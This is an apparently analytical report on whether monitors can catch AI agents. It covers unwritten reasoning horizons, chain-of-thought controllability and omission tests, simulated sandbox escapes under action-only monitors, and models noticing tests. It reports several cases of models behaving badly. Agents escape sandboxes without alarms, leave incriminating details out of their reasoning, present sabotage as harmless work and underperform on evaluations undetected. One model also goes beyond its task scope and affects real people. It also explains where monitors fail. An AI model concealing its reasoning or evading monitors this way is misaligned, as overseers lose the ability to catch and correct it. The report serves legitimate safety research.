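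A model that writes only one token can work on several parts of a problem in parallel, because it processes every token of the question. But its number of layers limits how many steps it can do in sequence, and mathematics problems often require many such steps.

The exact prompt can change the result a lot. When the same researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the question as filler, Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers had nothing to do with the problem, and a monitor would learn nothing from reading them. Filler lets a model do more computation in parallel, but it doesn't add layers. Some earlier models also did better at mathematics with filler.

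Test results can also be too high. If a problem and its answer were in a model's training data, the model can reproduce the answer without reasoning, however long the problem would take a person.

### How right and wrong answers become minutes

A time horizon is the difficulty of problem that a model solves half the time, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. To calculate one, researchers collect problems that range from very easy to very hard and put a human time on each, either by timing people or by estimating. They run the model on all of them and record which ones it gets right. Success usually falls as the human times get longer, and the researchers fit a curve to that fall. The usual choice is a logistic curve:

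p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × log₂(h / t)))

Here p(t) is the chance that the model solves a problem that takes a person t minutes, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero, so the chance is 50%. The slope, b, determines how quickly the chance of success falls as problems get longer. A computer searches for the values of h and b that make the observed right and wrong answers most likely.

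Suppose b is 1 and a problem would take a strong student 24 minutes. A model with a 6-minute horizon has a 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%, chance of solving it, because log₂(6/24) is −2. A model with a 40-minute horizon has about a 68% chance, because log₂(40/24) is about 0.74.

Going from 6 minutes to 40 takes about 2.7 doublings. Each doubling multiplies the odds of success on any given problem by the same factor, e^b. When b is 1, 2.7 doublings raise the odds about fifteenfold.

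The slope matters nearly as much as the horizon, and 1 may be too steep. The LessWrong researchers pooled many kinds of task and got slopes equivalent to roughly 0.2 to 0.4 in this formula. At a slope of 0.4, the two chances in the example become 31% and 57%, a much smaller change. The slope also determines how far a model is from being reliable. With a 40-minute horizon and a slope of 1, a model would solve 80% of problems that take a person 15 minutes, but with a slope of 0.4 it would reach 80% only on problems that take less than 4 minutes. A test made up entirely of mathematics would probably have a steeper curve than a mixture of tasks, so the true slope for AISI's test may lie between their estimates and 1.

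Phoenix Technology doesn't give AISI's formula or the success rate used for the 40-minute figure. The rate is most likely 50%, which is the convention. If AISI used a higher success rate, Astra's 50% horizon would be longer than 40 minutes.

### How the result compares with other measurements

The LessWrong researchers' mathematics result is the closest public check on AISI's. The earlier OpenAI model GPT-5.5 correctly answered 39% of 897 competition problems without written steps, and Astra answered 77%. They estimated Astra's horizon on these problems at about 24 minutes, with a 95% interval from 17 to 41 minutes.

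AISI's 40 minutes is near the top of that range. Different problems, prompts, or assumptions about the reference student's speed could explain the gap. But two groups have now found that Astra is far better than earlier models at solving mathematics problems without written steps, so AISI's result is unlikely to be an accident of its problem set.

A single horizon for unwritten reasoning in general is much harder to estimate. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* covers 37 benchmarks, including puzzles, programming and science questions. GPT-5.5's horizon across nearly all of them was 3 minutes, with a 95% interval from less than 1 minute to 62 minutes. The method mostly failed for Astra, which scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, leaving too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to half. A direct fit to the tasks with short answers gave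 2.5 hours, with no useful upper limit on the uncertainty.

To get a usable estimate, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with problems taking 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This brought the estimate down to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Removing the benchmarks on which Astra's performance hardly varied gave 9 minutes instead. The researchers' best guess was 15 to 40 minutes.

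A commenter on the post objected that nobody knows whether Astra would score zero on problems longer than two hours, as the researchers had assumed. The commenter thought that Astra has no well-defined horizon, and that if it had one, it would probably be "somewhere north of 8 minutes". The researchers agreed that the curve isn't really right and that the field needs longer benchmarks, but they thought their assumption was reasonable, partly because Astra does badly on some fairly short puzzles.

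The commenter seems to be right about the pooled figure. With one imaginary benchmark instead of ten, the estimate rises to more than an hour, so it depends heavily on that assumption. AISI's figure would have the same weakness if its set contained few problems that take much longer than 40 minutes.

### From unwritten mathematics to weaker monitoring

Concluding from the mathematics test that monitors will catch less requires three further assumptions. The first is that skill at unwritten mathematics carries over to planning something harmful. The second is that a model that can leave its planning out of the text will do so at least sometimes. The third is that unwritten planning works over a long agent task, which may involve hundreds of actions.

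OpenAI draws a similar conclusion from evidence it considers imperfect. It expects more intelligent systems to be harder to monitor through their reasoning, because models can reason without writing it down and are gaining more control over their chains of thought.

### Whether the skill carries over to planning

Astra's results on other tasks suggest that the skill carries over unevenly. The table shows some of these results from *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, all obtained without written steps.

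| Task | GPT-5.5 correct | Astra correct | Astra's horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistics puzzles | 31% | 52% | 32 min (17 min to 1.5 h) |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 24 min (17 to 41 min) |
| Turning plain English into computer commands | 77% | 85% | 13 min (6 min to 4.2 h) |
| Abstract pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% | 6 min (3 min to 1.6 h) |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 min (1.3 to 1.7 min) |
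| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 min (50 s to 2.1 min) |
| Tower of London | 37% | 70% | 17 s (14 to 23 s) |

The Tower of London is a puzzle psychologists use to test planning, in which the player moves coloured balls between pegs to reach a target arrangement. Astra's horizon on it is about 85 times shorter than its 40-minute horizon in mathematics. Its horizons on chess puzzles and Sudoku, which also require looking ahead and rejecting options that fail, are nearly as short. The mathematics figure therefore greatly overstates Astra's horizon on planning tasks like these.

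But a harmful plan may not be much like the Tower of London ball puzzle. The library agent needed only a few suitable commands and didn't have to search through thousands of possible sequences. Astra is much better at writing commands than at solving the puzzle. Its score on a set of open-ended questions about strategic scheming also rose from 36% to 85%. Those questions seem closer to the concern, but there are only 97 of them and they give no meaningful horizon.

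The filler helped with mathematics but lowered Astra's score by as much as 14 points on a second set of scheming questions, which had numerical answers.

Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, so the improvement is broad. Astra can probably also plan more without written steps than earlier models could. It is unclear how much more, and the mathematics figure is a poor guide.

### Whether a model leaves out what it doesn't need to write

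AISI's test required the models to answer without writing out their working. In ordinary use they can write it out, and they may still do so for problems they could solve without it. A student who can do a sum mentally may still write it down to reduce the risk of a mistake. Reinforcement learning similarly encourages models to write out their working, as long as doing so makes a correct answer more likely.

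There is also pressure to write less, since every token takes time and costs money. Even if a model learns to be brief without intending to hide anything, the monitor loses the evidence.

Astra shows some signs of this. Two days after its release, Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers thought the model did less of its reasoning in visible text. That was an early impression, and could be partly because the model needs fewer words for the same work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives firmer evidence. The company found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. This finding concerns what the model does as well as what it can do, but it doesn't show that better unwritten reasoning is the cause.

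Losing access to written reasoning weakens monitoring more for some agents than for others. In its early experiments, METR had agents try to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. Letting the monitor read GPT-5's reasoning raised the catch rate by more than 50 percentage points, but the effect was much smaller with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR suggested this might be because it had only summaries of Sonnet's reasoning, or because monitors caught Sonnet so often from its actions that reading its reasoning could add little. If the second explanation is right, unwritten reasoning hinders a monitor mainly when the agent's actions don't reveal the side task.

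METR also found that when monitors saw only actions, the agent's chance of evading the monitor seemed to depend on how capable it was relative to the monitor, as measured by their time horizons on ordinary tasks with reasoning allowed. A stronger monitor might therefore make up for some of the missing reasoning text. But developers often want a cheaper monitor, because it has to read everything the agent does.

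### Whether it works over a long task

An agent can split a task across many unwritten thoughts. Each of its actions adds text that it can read later, such as a command, an error message or the contents of a file. It can look at the state of the work, decide on the next action, and repeat. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that a model could repeat its unwritten planning any number of times during a long task.

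The library agent, for instance, could base each decision on what was in front of it at the time, so it did not need to store a plan.

Other plans depend on a conclusion that the agent reached much earlier and didn't write down. When the model processes later tokens, it can reuse some internal results from earlier ones, but if it computed a result in one of its last layers, few layers remain to build on it. To start a new line of reasoning from it, the model has to write it down or work it out again.

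Astra can fit longer chains of steps into a single pass than its predecessor. In one test, each answer was the key to the next lookup, so the model had to do the lookups in order. Astra solved every problem with chains of up to ten lookups, while GPT-5.5 solved 63%. One suggested reason is a looped design, which runs text through the same layers more than once. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, describes this as a rumour and leaves open whether it would explain hidden reasoning.

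Errors also compound over a long task. Suppose, again for illustration, that a plan needs ten unwritten decisions, each as hard as a 10-minute mathematics problem, and that one mistake ruins it. With a slope of 1, a model with a 6-minute horizon gets each decision right about 32% of the time and all ten about once in 80,000 attempts. A model with a 40-minute horizon gets each one right 88% of the time and all ten 28% of the time. But if the slope is 0.4, the 40-minute model completes the plan only about 2% of the time.

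Real agents can often recover from a mistake by seeing an error message and trying again, so the true rates could be higher. But a failed attempt at something forbidden leaves a trace that even an action-only monitor might notice.

### Whether the most harmful plans still need writing

The main reply to this worry is that the most harmful plans may be far beyond what a model can do without writing. Korbak and colleagues thought it likely that many of the most severe risks involve long planning, and 40 minutes of a student's time is short compared with the weeks or months a person might need to prepare serious sabotage. Another commenter on the LessWrong post similarly argued that 15 to 60 minutes is too little for real long-term planning or for evading good monitors, if AI companies are reasonably competent.

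OpenAI has some evidence for this view. It saw no sign that Astra disguised its reasoning as text about something else, which is one way a model could hide a long plan. OpenAI concluded that the risk of evasion "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks". If so, a model would still have to write out its reasoning for a complicated task in text that a monitor can read.

This is a good reply for now, but only if the measured horizons are about right. They could be too low if testers haven't found the best prompt, as the filler result suggests, or if a model deliberately does badly. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform in evaluations without being detected when told to try, although nothing suggests that it did so in these mathematics tests.

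The reply also gets weaker as horizons grow. Two more doublings would raise the figure from 40 minutes to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Astra's jump alone is a poor basis for predicting when that would happen, since a single design change may have caused much of it.

Some harmful acts, such as copying a password, don't take long planning. The new result changes fairly little for these, because earlier models didn't need to write out their reasoning for them either. It most affects acts of moderate difficulty, for which earlier models had to write out their reasoning but Astra may not have to.

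Nobody has published how long harmful plans take humans, so it's hard to say how many fall into that middle group. AISI's June test of Claude Mythos 5 comes closest to an answer, because it involved a harmful side task and a monitor. In that test, the model could often do harm without written reasoning, but it seemed to need written reasoning to do so discreetly.

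## Tests of whether models can control what their reasoning reveals

A model that has to write out its reasoning may still be able to choose what it includes. The library agent could write pages about duplicate names and never mention the maintenance password. A monitor that reads reasoning therefore depends on the agent being unable, or at least not inclined, to leave out such details.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* defined chain-of-thought controllability as a model's ability to control properties of its chain of thought in ways that reduce monitorability. This is hard to measure directly because the test would ideally use models that already pursue bad goals and have a reason to evade a monitor. As a simpler proxy, OpenAI tested whether models can follow a user's instructions about their reasoning text.

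### How researchers score it

A researcher might ask a model when a train will arrive if it leaves at 14:10 and travels 180 kilometres at 120 kilometres an hour, and tell the model not to use the word "speed" in its reasoning. The model complies if it writes "180 divided by 120 is 1.5 hours, so it gets in at 15:40". It fails if it writes "time is distance over speed", even though its answer will probably be right. Under a strict scoring rule, it also fails if it writes "I must remember not to say speed".

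Suppose the model tries 100 problems like this. It keeps the forbidden word out of its reasoning in 30 of them and answers 24 of those correctly. It uses the word in the other 70 and answers 63 of those correctly. Its compliance rate is 30%, and it both complies and answers correctly 24% of the time. It is right in 80% of the runs where it complies and 90% of the runs where it doesn't, so obeying the instruction may make the problems slightly harder.

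OpenAI's controllability score is the compliance rate alone, regardless of whether the answer is right. The 24% figure would be more informative for monitoring, because an agent that could keep a plan out of its reasoning only by losing track of the plan would be much less worrying.

### The baseline from March 2026

OpenAI's test suite, CoT-Control, contains more than 13,000 tasks. Each pairs a problem from an existing benchmark, such as a difficult science question or a repair to real software, with one instruction about the chain of thought. The instructions include avoiding certain words relevant to the problem, writing only in lower case, and adding a given word to the end of every sentence.

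OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models, and the frontier models among them complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. According to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking complied 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long, and the older GPT-5.2 Thinking complied 0.2% of the time.

The models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so they had not simply misunderstood it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised compliance slightly. An automated search for better prompts also raised it, but the gains mostly disappeared when OpenAI tried new kinds of instruction, such as writing without spaces between words.

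Larger open-weight models did somewhat better than smaller ones, though the advantage tapered off. All the models OpenAI compared in this way got worse as they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning on mathematics cut compliance by more than a factor of ten in one small model, but OpenAI reported in November that reinforcement learning can also increase control.

OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time, and began reporting it for new models as an early warning. That was a reasonable reading of the scores, but OpenAI also said it didn't know why they were so low, which made it hard to predict how long they would stay low.

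### Why reasoning is harder to control than answers

Models that fail to follow these instructions in their reasoning readily follow them in their final answers. This may be partly because developers train models to follow instructions in their answers and mostly don't grade the reasoning.

*The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) offers a more specific explanation. They found that two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, begin nearly all their reasoning with the word "Okay". Qwen gave that word a probability of 99.89% without an instruction about its reasoning and 99.40% with one. If the instruction was to write in capitals, a model that began with "Okay" had already failed. On four instructions of this sort, about 98% of the failed responses broke the rule with their first token.

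The instructions made a first word that complied with them more likely, but the total probability of all such words still averaged below 0.25%. Some of the low scores therefore reflect a rigid habit in how models begin their reasoning, and are weak evidence of how well a model could control the rest of it. This makes the March results a bit less reassuring, because a change in training could probably remove such a habit unintentionally.

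The habit explains much less about omission, because a model can start with "Okay" and still leave out what it was told to leave out.

Van Deventer and colleagues found other signs that omission is a separate ability. They gave twelve models eight instructions, six to add something or change the style and two to leave something out. Models that were good at one of the six tended to be good at the others, with an average correlation of 0.61. Performance on the two omission instructions was also correlated, at 0.74. The average correlation between the two groups was −0.29. With only twelve models, that is too weak to show that skill at one kind of instruction comes at the expense of the other, but it suggests that they don't improve together.

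Models that were good at adding or restyling text were mostly easier to monitor, while those that were good at omission were often harder to monitor. An overall score that combines these skills could rise because models have learned to reason in lower case, which would hardly affect monitoring. Van Deventer and colleagues recommend reporting omission separately. AISI's December test focused on omission, so it is more relevant to monitoring than an overall score would be.

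### What AISI found in December

Phoenix Technology reports that recent models did better than earlier ones in AISI's omission test, but still had difficulty keeping the specified content out when their reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. It gives no scores for individual models. The table lists scores from other tests, including the one AISI ran in June.

| Model | Compliance | Test |
|---|---|---|
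| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.2% | CoT-Control at 10,000 characters, from The Decoder |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.3% | CoT-Control at 10,000 characters, from The Decoder |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 2.9% | Eight instructions, Van Deventer and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8% | Eight instructions, Van Deventer and colleagues |
| GLM-5.2 | 50% | Eight instructions, Van Deventer and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | AISI's June test |
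| Claude Mythos 5 | 64% | AISI's June test |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 78% | AISI's June test |

Models can be compared only within a test, because the instructions, prompts and lengths of reasoning differ between tests, and Van Deventer and colleagues gave partial credit. The table therefore doesn't show a rise from 0.2% to 78%. Even so, GLM-5.2's 50% shows that poor control is not a fixed feature of reasoning models.

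Other evidence partly supports AISI's trend. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the newest model is not always the best at this, as the two Mythos scores in the table show. In October, Cheng (2026) wrote in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro still had stronger control than all current models. Nobody noticed this when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out because CoT-Control didn't exist yet.

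Another commenter replied that Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to be an outlier in several ways, which may be right. But Cheng also observed that Gemini models in general, including the weaker ones, have more control than OpenAI's. If so, a company's training methods probably matter as well as how recent or capable its models are, and a comparison of "recent" with "earlier" models could depend partly on which companies' models are in each group.

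### How far length protects a monitor

A model may do badly on long texts simply because it has more chances to slip. If it has a constant chance *q* of mentioning the forbidden content in each 1,000 words, its chance of getting through *n* thousand words without a slip is:

chance = (1 − *q*)^*n*

If a model had a 2% chance of slipping in every 1,000 words, it would succeed 98% of the time at 1,000 words, 82% at 10,000 and 55% at 30,000, even though its control would be no worse at the end of the text than at the beginning. If later models halved the slip rate, success at 30,000 words would rise to 74%, and the length at which models fail would then keep growing. But slips may not be so evenly spread. A model might forget the instruction altogether after a while, which would be a different weakness for developers to track.

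A careful monitor could catch the library agent if it mentions the maintenance password even once in 30,000 words. But the length of the reasoning, like the need to write it out, gives little protection against simple misbehaviour, such as using a password the agent has just found.

What the model has to leave out also matters. An agent that avoids the word "password" but writes about "the login details in the settings file" passes a forbidden-word test without hiding anything, so these tests can make models look better at hiding things than they are. They can also make models look worse, because the forbidden words in CoT-Control are relevant to the problem and the model has to find a way around them while it works. The library agent, by contrast, could do all its reasoning about duplicate records without mentioning the login.

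### Whether models that can omit things do so unasked

Phoenix Technology writes that AISI limits its finding to tests in which it explicitly told models what to omit, and that AISI's report has no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use. The scores therefore measure how well models can leave out something a monitor needs, not how often they do so when nobody has told them to. The two can differ greatly, just as most people could lie convincingly about what they had for lunch but hardly anyone does.

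Still, a model's ability to edit its reasoning matters even when it shows no inclination to do so. If a model can't edit its reasoning, a monitor can trust the text without knowing much about the model's aims. Once the model can, trusting the text means trusting the model not to edit it, and developers usually want a monitor because they aren't sure they can trust the model.

Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) report the most direct experiment on the link in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, to control the style of its reasoning on ordinary mathematics problems, without any examples of evading a monitor. They then gave the model hidden side tasks along with its main tasks, and had GPT-5.5 check its reasoning for signs of the side tasks.

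The monitor scored 0.94 with the original model on Guan and colleagues' measure, where 1 is perfect. After the training, it scored 0.68 when the model had no instruction to hide anything in its reasoning and 0.22 when it had one. Yong and colleagues had set the monitor to raise a false alarm in about 5% of innocent runs. If that rate held, the monitor caught roughly 99% of the side tasks before the training, 72% after it without the instruction, and 23% after it with the instruction.

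The 0.68 figure bears on inclination because the model left more out of its reasoning without being told to conceal anything. Shorter reasoning does not fully explain the drop, which remained when Yong and colleagues compared texts of similar length. But they did not identify the mechanism, and practice at writing in unfamiliar styles may have directly changed the model's habits, leading it to mention fewer things for reasons unrelated to control. They also made this model specially for the experiment and assigned it the side tasks. Greater control can therefore come with less disclosure, but it remains open whether it does in the models companies sell.

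The effect was smaller when the side task was hard. The trained model's score was 0.16 below the original model's on physics side tasks it could solve without written reasoning, but only 0.07 below on those that required it. A larger model with the same training, Kimi-K2.6, was close to fully monitorable on longer agent tasks, as long as it had no instruction to hide. When Yong and colleagues told the trained models to describe any hidden task openly, monitoring generally improved, which suggests that models can also use control over their reasoning to disclose what they are doing.

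Among released models, GPT-6 Astra fits the worrying pattern because it has more control over its reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to write down incriminating information. But its skill at reasoning without writing could explain the missing information just as well as deliberate concealment. OpenAI found that agents write noticeably less once they know of a monitor. This is closer to evidence that models are inclined to conceal their reasoning, although agents can write less without choosing what to leave out.

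Researchers could learn more by testing many released models twice on the same tasks, with and without an instruction to omit something. If the models that are best at omitting on request also omit the most when not asked to, on tasks of similar difficulty and with reasoning of similar length, AISI's scores would be a useful warning about ordinary behaviour. If not, the scores would mostly show what a model could do if something else went wrong with it. The correlations that Van Deventer and colleagues found are a start, but twelve models and two omission instructions are too few to settle the question.

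Developers could also search their own logs for cases in which an agent's actions alone show that it broke a rule, count how often its reasoning mentioned the violation, and compare the results for models with different omission scores. The count would miss violations that neither the actions nor the reasoning revealed, so it would probably overstate how often models disclose violations in their reasoning.

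## Simulated sandbox escapes under a monitor that sees only actions

A monitor that never reads a model's reasoning can't be misled by gaps in it, but it sees only the model's actions. AISI tested such a monitor by asking models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what an agent can reach and do. Developers use sandboxes to contain mistakes. If the library had given its agent a copy of the membership database on an isolated machine, the agent could have ruined every record in the copy without affecting any members.

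An agent escapes if it reaches or does something outside those limits. Researchers can study this safely by putting one sandbox inside another. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), for example, the model works in a container, a common type of sandbox, and the container runs inside a virtual machine that still confines the model if it escapes the container.

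In each episode of AISI's test, the model could refuse or try to escape. An attempt could succeed or fail, and the monitor could raise an alarm or not. AISI's main measure is the share of attempts that succeeded without an alarm.

### The results

Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, escaped the weakest sandbox without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, according to Phoenix Technology. The rate was 32% for DERWENT, the newest model, and below 15% for the models AISI had tested earlier.

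The monitor caught nearly all the cases in which getting out took the most complex actions. One likely reason is that a longer escape gives a monitor more chances to notice something. If it has a chance *d* of recognising each suspicious action, and an escape takes *k* of them, then:

chance of an alarm = 1 − (1 − *d*)^*k*

If the monitor had a 20% chance of detecting each action, it would catch about half of three-action escapes and 96% of fifteen-action escapes. Complex actions may also look less like ordinary work, which would make each one easier to spot.

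In either case, fewer attempts to escape a stronger sandbox succeed, and the successful ones are easier to notice. But this protection could shrink if later models find simpler ways out. Weak sandboxes also matter in practice, because people misconfigure sandboxes. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* found that frontier models could reliably escape containers with common real-world faults, and could sometimes escape harder ones.

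### What the refusals do to the figures

Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its episodes, and AISI left those out of the 45%. In 100 episodes, the model would therefore make about 36 attempts, and about 16 of them would end in an undetected escape:

100 × (1 − 0.64) × 0.45 ≈ 16

This assumes that the model refused equally often in every sandbox, since the 64% covers all its episodes and the 45% covers only those in the weakest sandbox. The result would be about 23 if the model refused half the time there, and 9 if it refused 80% of the time.

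The 45% is the right figure for judging what happens once the model tries to escape. A developer needs it to plan for a model whose refusals have failed, perhaps because a user got around them or further training weakened them. It is also closer to what matters for a model that wants to escape for its own reasons, since such a model wouldn't refuse.

The 16% is the right figure for how often someone making this request would get an undetected escape from this version of the model under this monitor. It counts refusals as protection, which is reasonable as long as the model keeps refusing. Refusals protect less against someone who can keep asking until the model agrees.

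Refusal rates also make it hard to compare models. The table shows how many undetected escapes would occur in 100 episodes at different refusal rates. Only the refusal rate for Mythos 5.2 is known.

| Model | Undetected escapes per 100 attempts | Per 100 episodes, with no refusals | Per 100 episodes, with 50% refusals | Per 100 episodes, with 64% refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 45 | – | – | 16 (reported refusal rate) |
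| DERWENT | 32 | 32 | 16 | 12 |
| Earlier models | Under 15 | Under 15 | Under 8 | Under 6 |

An earlier model that never refused and escaped unnoticed in 14% of its attempts would produce 14 undetected escapes in 100 episodes, almost as many as Mythos 5.2. So the rate of undetected escapes has at least tripled per attempt but may have barely changed per request. DERWENT's rate per request could be twice that of Mythos 5.2, or somewhat lower than it.

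The rates per attempt aren't fully comparable either, because a model may not refuse at random. Suppose two equally skilled models would each escape unnoticed in 60% of 50 easy episodes and 10% of 50 hard ones if they attempted them all. One model never refuses, so its rate per attempt is 35%. The other model's rate is 60% if it refuses all the hard episodes and 10% if it refuses all the easy ones.

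It is therefore unclear what Mythos 5.2 would have scored if it had never refused. The rate would be 16% if every refused episode would have failed or set off an alarm, and 80% if every one would have ended in an undetected escape. Both extremes are implausible, but the true figure could be well above or below 45%.

Refusals also leave fewer attempts to measure. If AISI ran 100 episodes of Mythos 5.2 in the weakest sandbox, the 36 attempts would give a 95% interval from about 29% to 61%. The whole interval is above the earlier models' 15%, but it includes DERWENT's 32%. With 1,000 episodes, the interval would narrow to between 40% and 50%. Unless the number of episodes is known, the gap between the two newest models and the earlier ones deserves more weight than the gap between Mythos 5.2 and DERWENT.

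### Willingness, escape and silence

The chance of an undetected escape in any one episode is the product of three others:

chance = (model tries) × (it gets out, if it tries) × (no alarm, if it gets out)

AISI's 45% figure combines how often a model escapes with how often its escapes avoid an alarm. A model would score 45% if it escaped in 90% of its attempts and avoided an alarm in half of those escapes, or if it escaped in half of its attempts and avoided an alarm in 90% of those escapes. The first case mainly calls for a stronger sandbox and the second for a better monitor, so it would help to know the two rates separately.

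It would also help to know how the other 55% of attempts ended. Some presumably set off an alarm, while others may have failed without one. A quiet failure is less reassuring, because outside a test the agent could simply try again. Suppose that the first alarm ends the run, that the agent keeps trying until then, and that its chances stay the same. Its chance of eventually getting out unnoticed is then:

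chance = *s* / (*s* + *a*)

Here *s* is the chance that an attempt ends in an undetected escape, and *a* is the chance that it sets off an alarm. If *s* is 45%, the result is 45% when all the other attempts set off an alarm, 62% when half of them do, and 82% when only one in ten of all attempts does.

Willingness is the hardest of the three to interpret. AISI asked the models to escape, so a model that complied may have taken the request as permission. Mythos 5.2 tried in 36% of episodes, but this isn't evidence of a desire to escape.

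### How much of the rise is general competence

A model that gets better at general computer work should also get better at escaping. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports improvements in areas including coding and reasoning, which are both useful for finding a way out of a restricted system. A more competent model can also set off fewer alarms, because it makes fewer mistakes for a monitor to notice. The model could therefore have improved at both parts of the 45%, escaping and avoiding alarms, without getting better at deception specifically.

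Some evidence suggests that the rise isn't only due to models getting better at escaping. By March 2026, frontier models could already escape reliably from containers with common faults. If AISI's weakest sandbox was about that easy, the earlier models could probably escape it too, and much of the rise would have to come from avoiding alarms. This evidence is fairly weak because the two sets of sandboxes may differ a lot in difficulty.

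An undetected escape is just as harmful if it results from general competence, but the cause affects what developers can do about it. The monitor is usually a language model too, so it can benefit from the same progress. The earlier tests by METR and AISI both suggest that a stronger monitor catches more. If AISI kept the same monitor while the agents improved, the rate of undetected escapes would have risen, though a developer who upgraded both might have seen little change.

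AISI could check this by having a newer monitor, set to the same rate of false alarms on innocent work, review the saved records of old and new episodes. If the miss rate for Mythos 5.2 fell back below 15%, the old monitor would account for most of the problem. If the new monitor still missed far more of Mythos 5.2's escapes than of the earlier models', the newer model's actions would contain fewer signs of an escape.

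Upgrading to the most capable monitor available may mean using a copy of the agent, which could share whatever flaw made the agent misbehave. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) notes that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and it therefore lists the monitor's trustworthiness among the claims that outside evaluators should test.

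### What an action-only monitor misses

AISI's test was in one respect easier for the monitor than ordinary work would be, because an agent has either crossed the sandbox's boundary or it hasn't. By contrast, whether the library agent did anything wrong depends on what the librarian had allowed.

The agent's reasoning would often settle such cases. An earlier sabotage test by UK AISI suggests what a monitor can miss without it. The researchers gave models a work history that already contained reasoning about sabotage. In 65% of the cases in which Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless. The rate was 5–8% for two older models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the researchers don't know what caused the difference.

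An action-only monitor would see work presented as harmless and have to find the sabotage in the work itself. A monitor that also read the reasoning would probably have caught some of the sandbox escapes that AISI's monitor missed. But reading the reasoning might help less with later models if they write down less of what a monitor needs.

How bad the 45% figure is also depends on how many false alarms the monitor raised. If the monitor was already interrupting a lot of harmless work, a developer could not easily catch more escapes by making it more sensitive.

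### Protections outside the test

A real agent that evades its monitor may still face other defences. AISI describes AI monitors as working alongside traditional security and network monitoring. For example, if an agent left its sandbox unnoticed, internet controls like those AISI tightened after its cyber incident might stop it from connecting to anything outside. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sandboxes, classifiers that block actions, reviews of code changes, and monitoring after the fact among the company's internal protections.

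How much these layers add depends on whether they fail in the same cases. If a later review caught half of the 16 undetected escapes in 100 episodes, 8 would remain. But a reviewer that saw the same list of actions as the first monitor might miss nearly all 16. Network monitoring uses different evidence, so it is more likely to catch some of them. A review that finds an escape a week later may also be too late to prevent harm.

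The test also leaves out the response to an alarm. A human reviewer might dismiss a real escape as another false alarm. Some agents may have no monitor at all, so monika_j and Hobbhahn want evaluators to check that monitors cover every internal use of a developer's models, separately from checking how well the monitors detect misbehaviour.

### Attempts nobody requested

The risk in ordinary use depends mostly on how often agents try to exceed their limits without being asked, which UK AISI's sandbox test doesn't measure. In the earlier sabotage test, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 did not attempt sabotage spontaneously. That is encouraging, although models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

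The incident in AISI's cyber tests is evidence in the other direction. The testers asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic reports that in 9 of 43 runs (about 21%), the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. Mythos 5 is older than Mythos 5.2, and its task already involved hacking, so that rate is a poor guide to how often an agent would overstep while merging library records.

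The incident still shows why a high refusal rate is only limited reassurance. A model may refuse to break out of a sandbox when told to, because the request sounds harmful, yet cross a boundary that blocks a goal it has accepted. Nobody asked the library agent to exceed its permissions, so it had no such request to refuse.

Even rare attempts add up when a developer runs agents on a large scale. Suppose one session in a million includes an unrequested attempt to leave a sandbox. Ten million sessions would then include about ten attempts, and at Mythos 5.2's rate four or five of them would succeed without an alarm. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how often such attempts occur, and the true rate could be a hundred times higher or lower than one in a million. Developers could search their own logs for attempts, but an action-only monitor would miss the same escapes again.

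## Transcripts in which models noticed tests and monitors

A test can show how often agents overstep their limits without being asked to only if they behave roughly as they would in real use. Suppose the library agent notices that all the members have invented addresses and writes "this might be a test". It may still merge records exactly as before. If it finds a log showing that another program reviews its commands, it knows it is being monitored, but a real library might monitor it too. Either discovery distorts the results only if it changes what the agent does, for example by leading it to leave alone a password it would otherwise have used.

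Most of this evidence is observational. Researchers read what models wrote during a test, or have another model classify it, and count how often the models wrote that they suspected they were being tested or monitored. These counts don't show whether suspicion changed a model's behaviour. Testing that requires changing what the model believes while keeping everything else the same.

### What AISI and OpenAI observed

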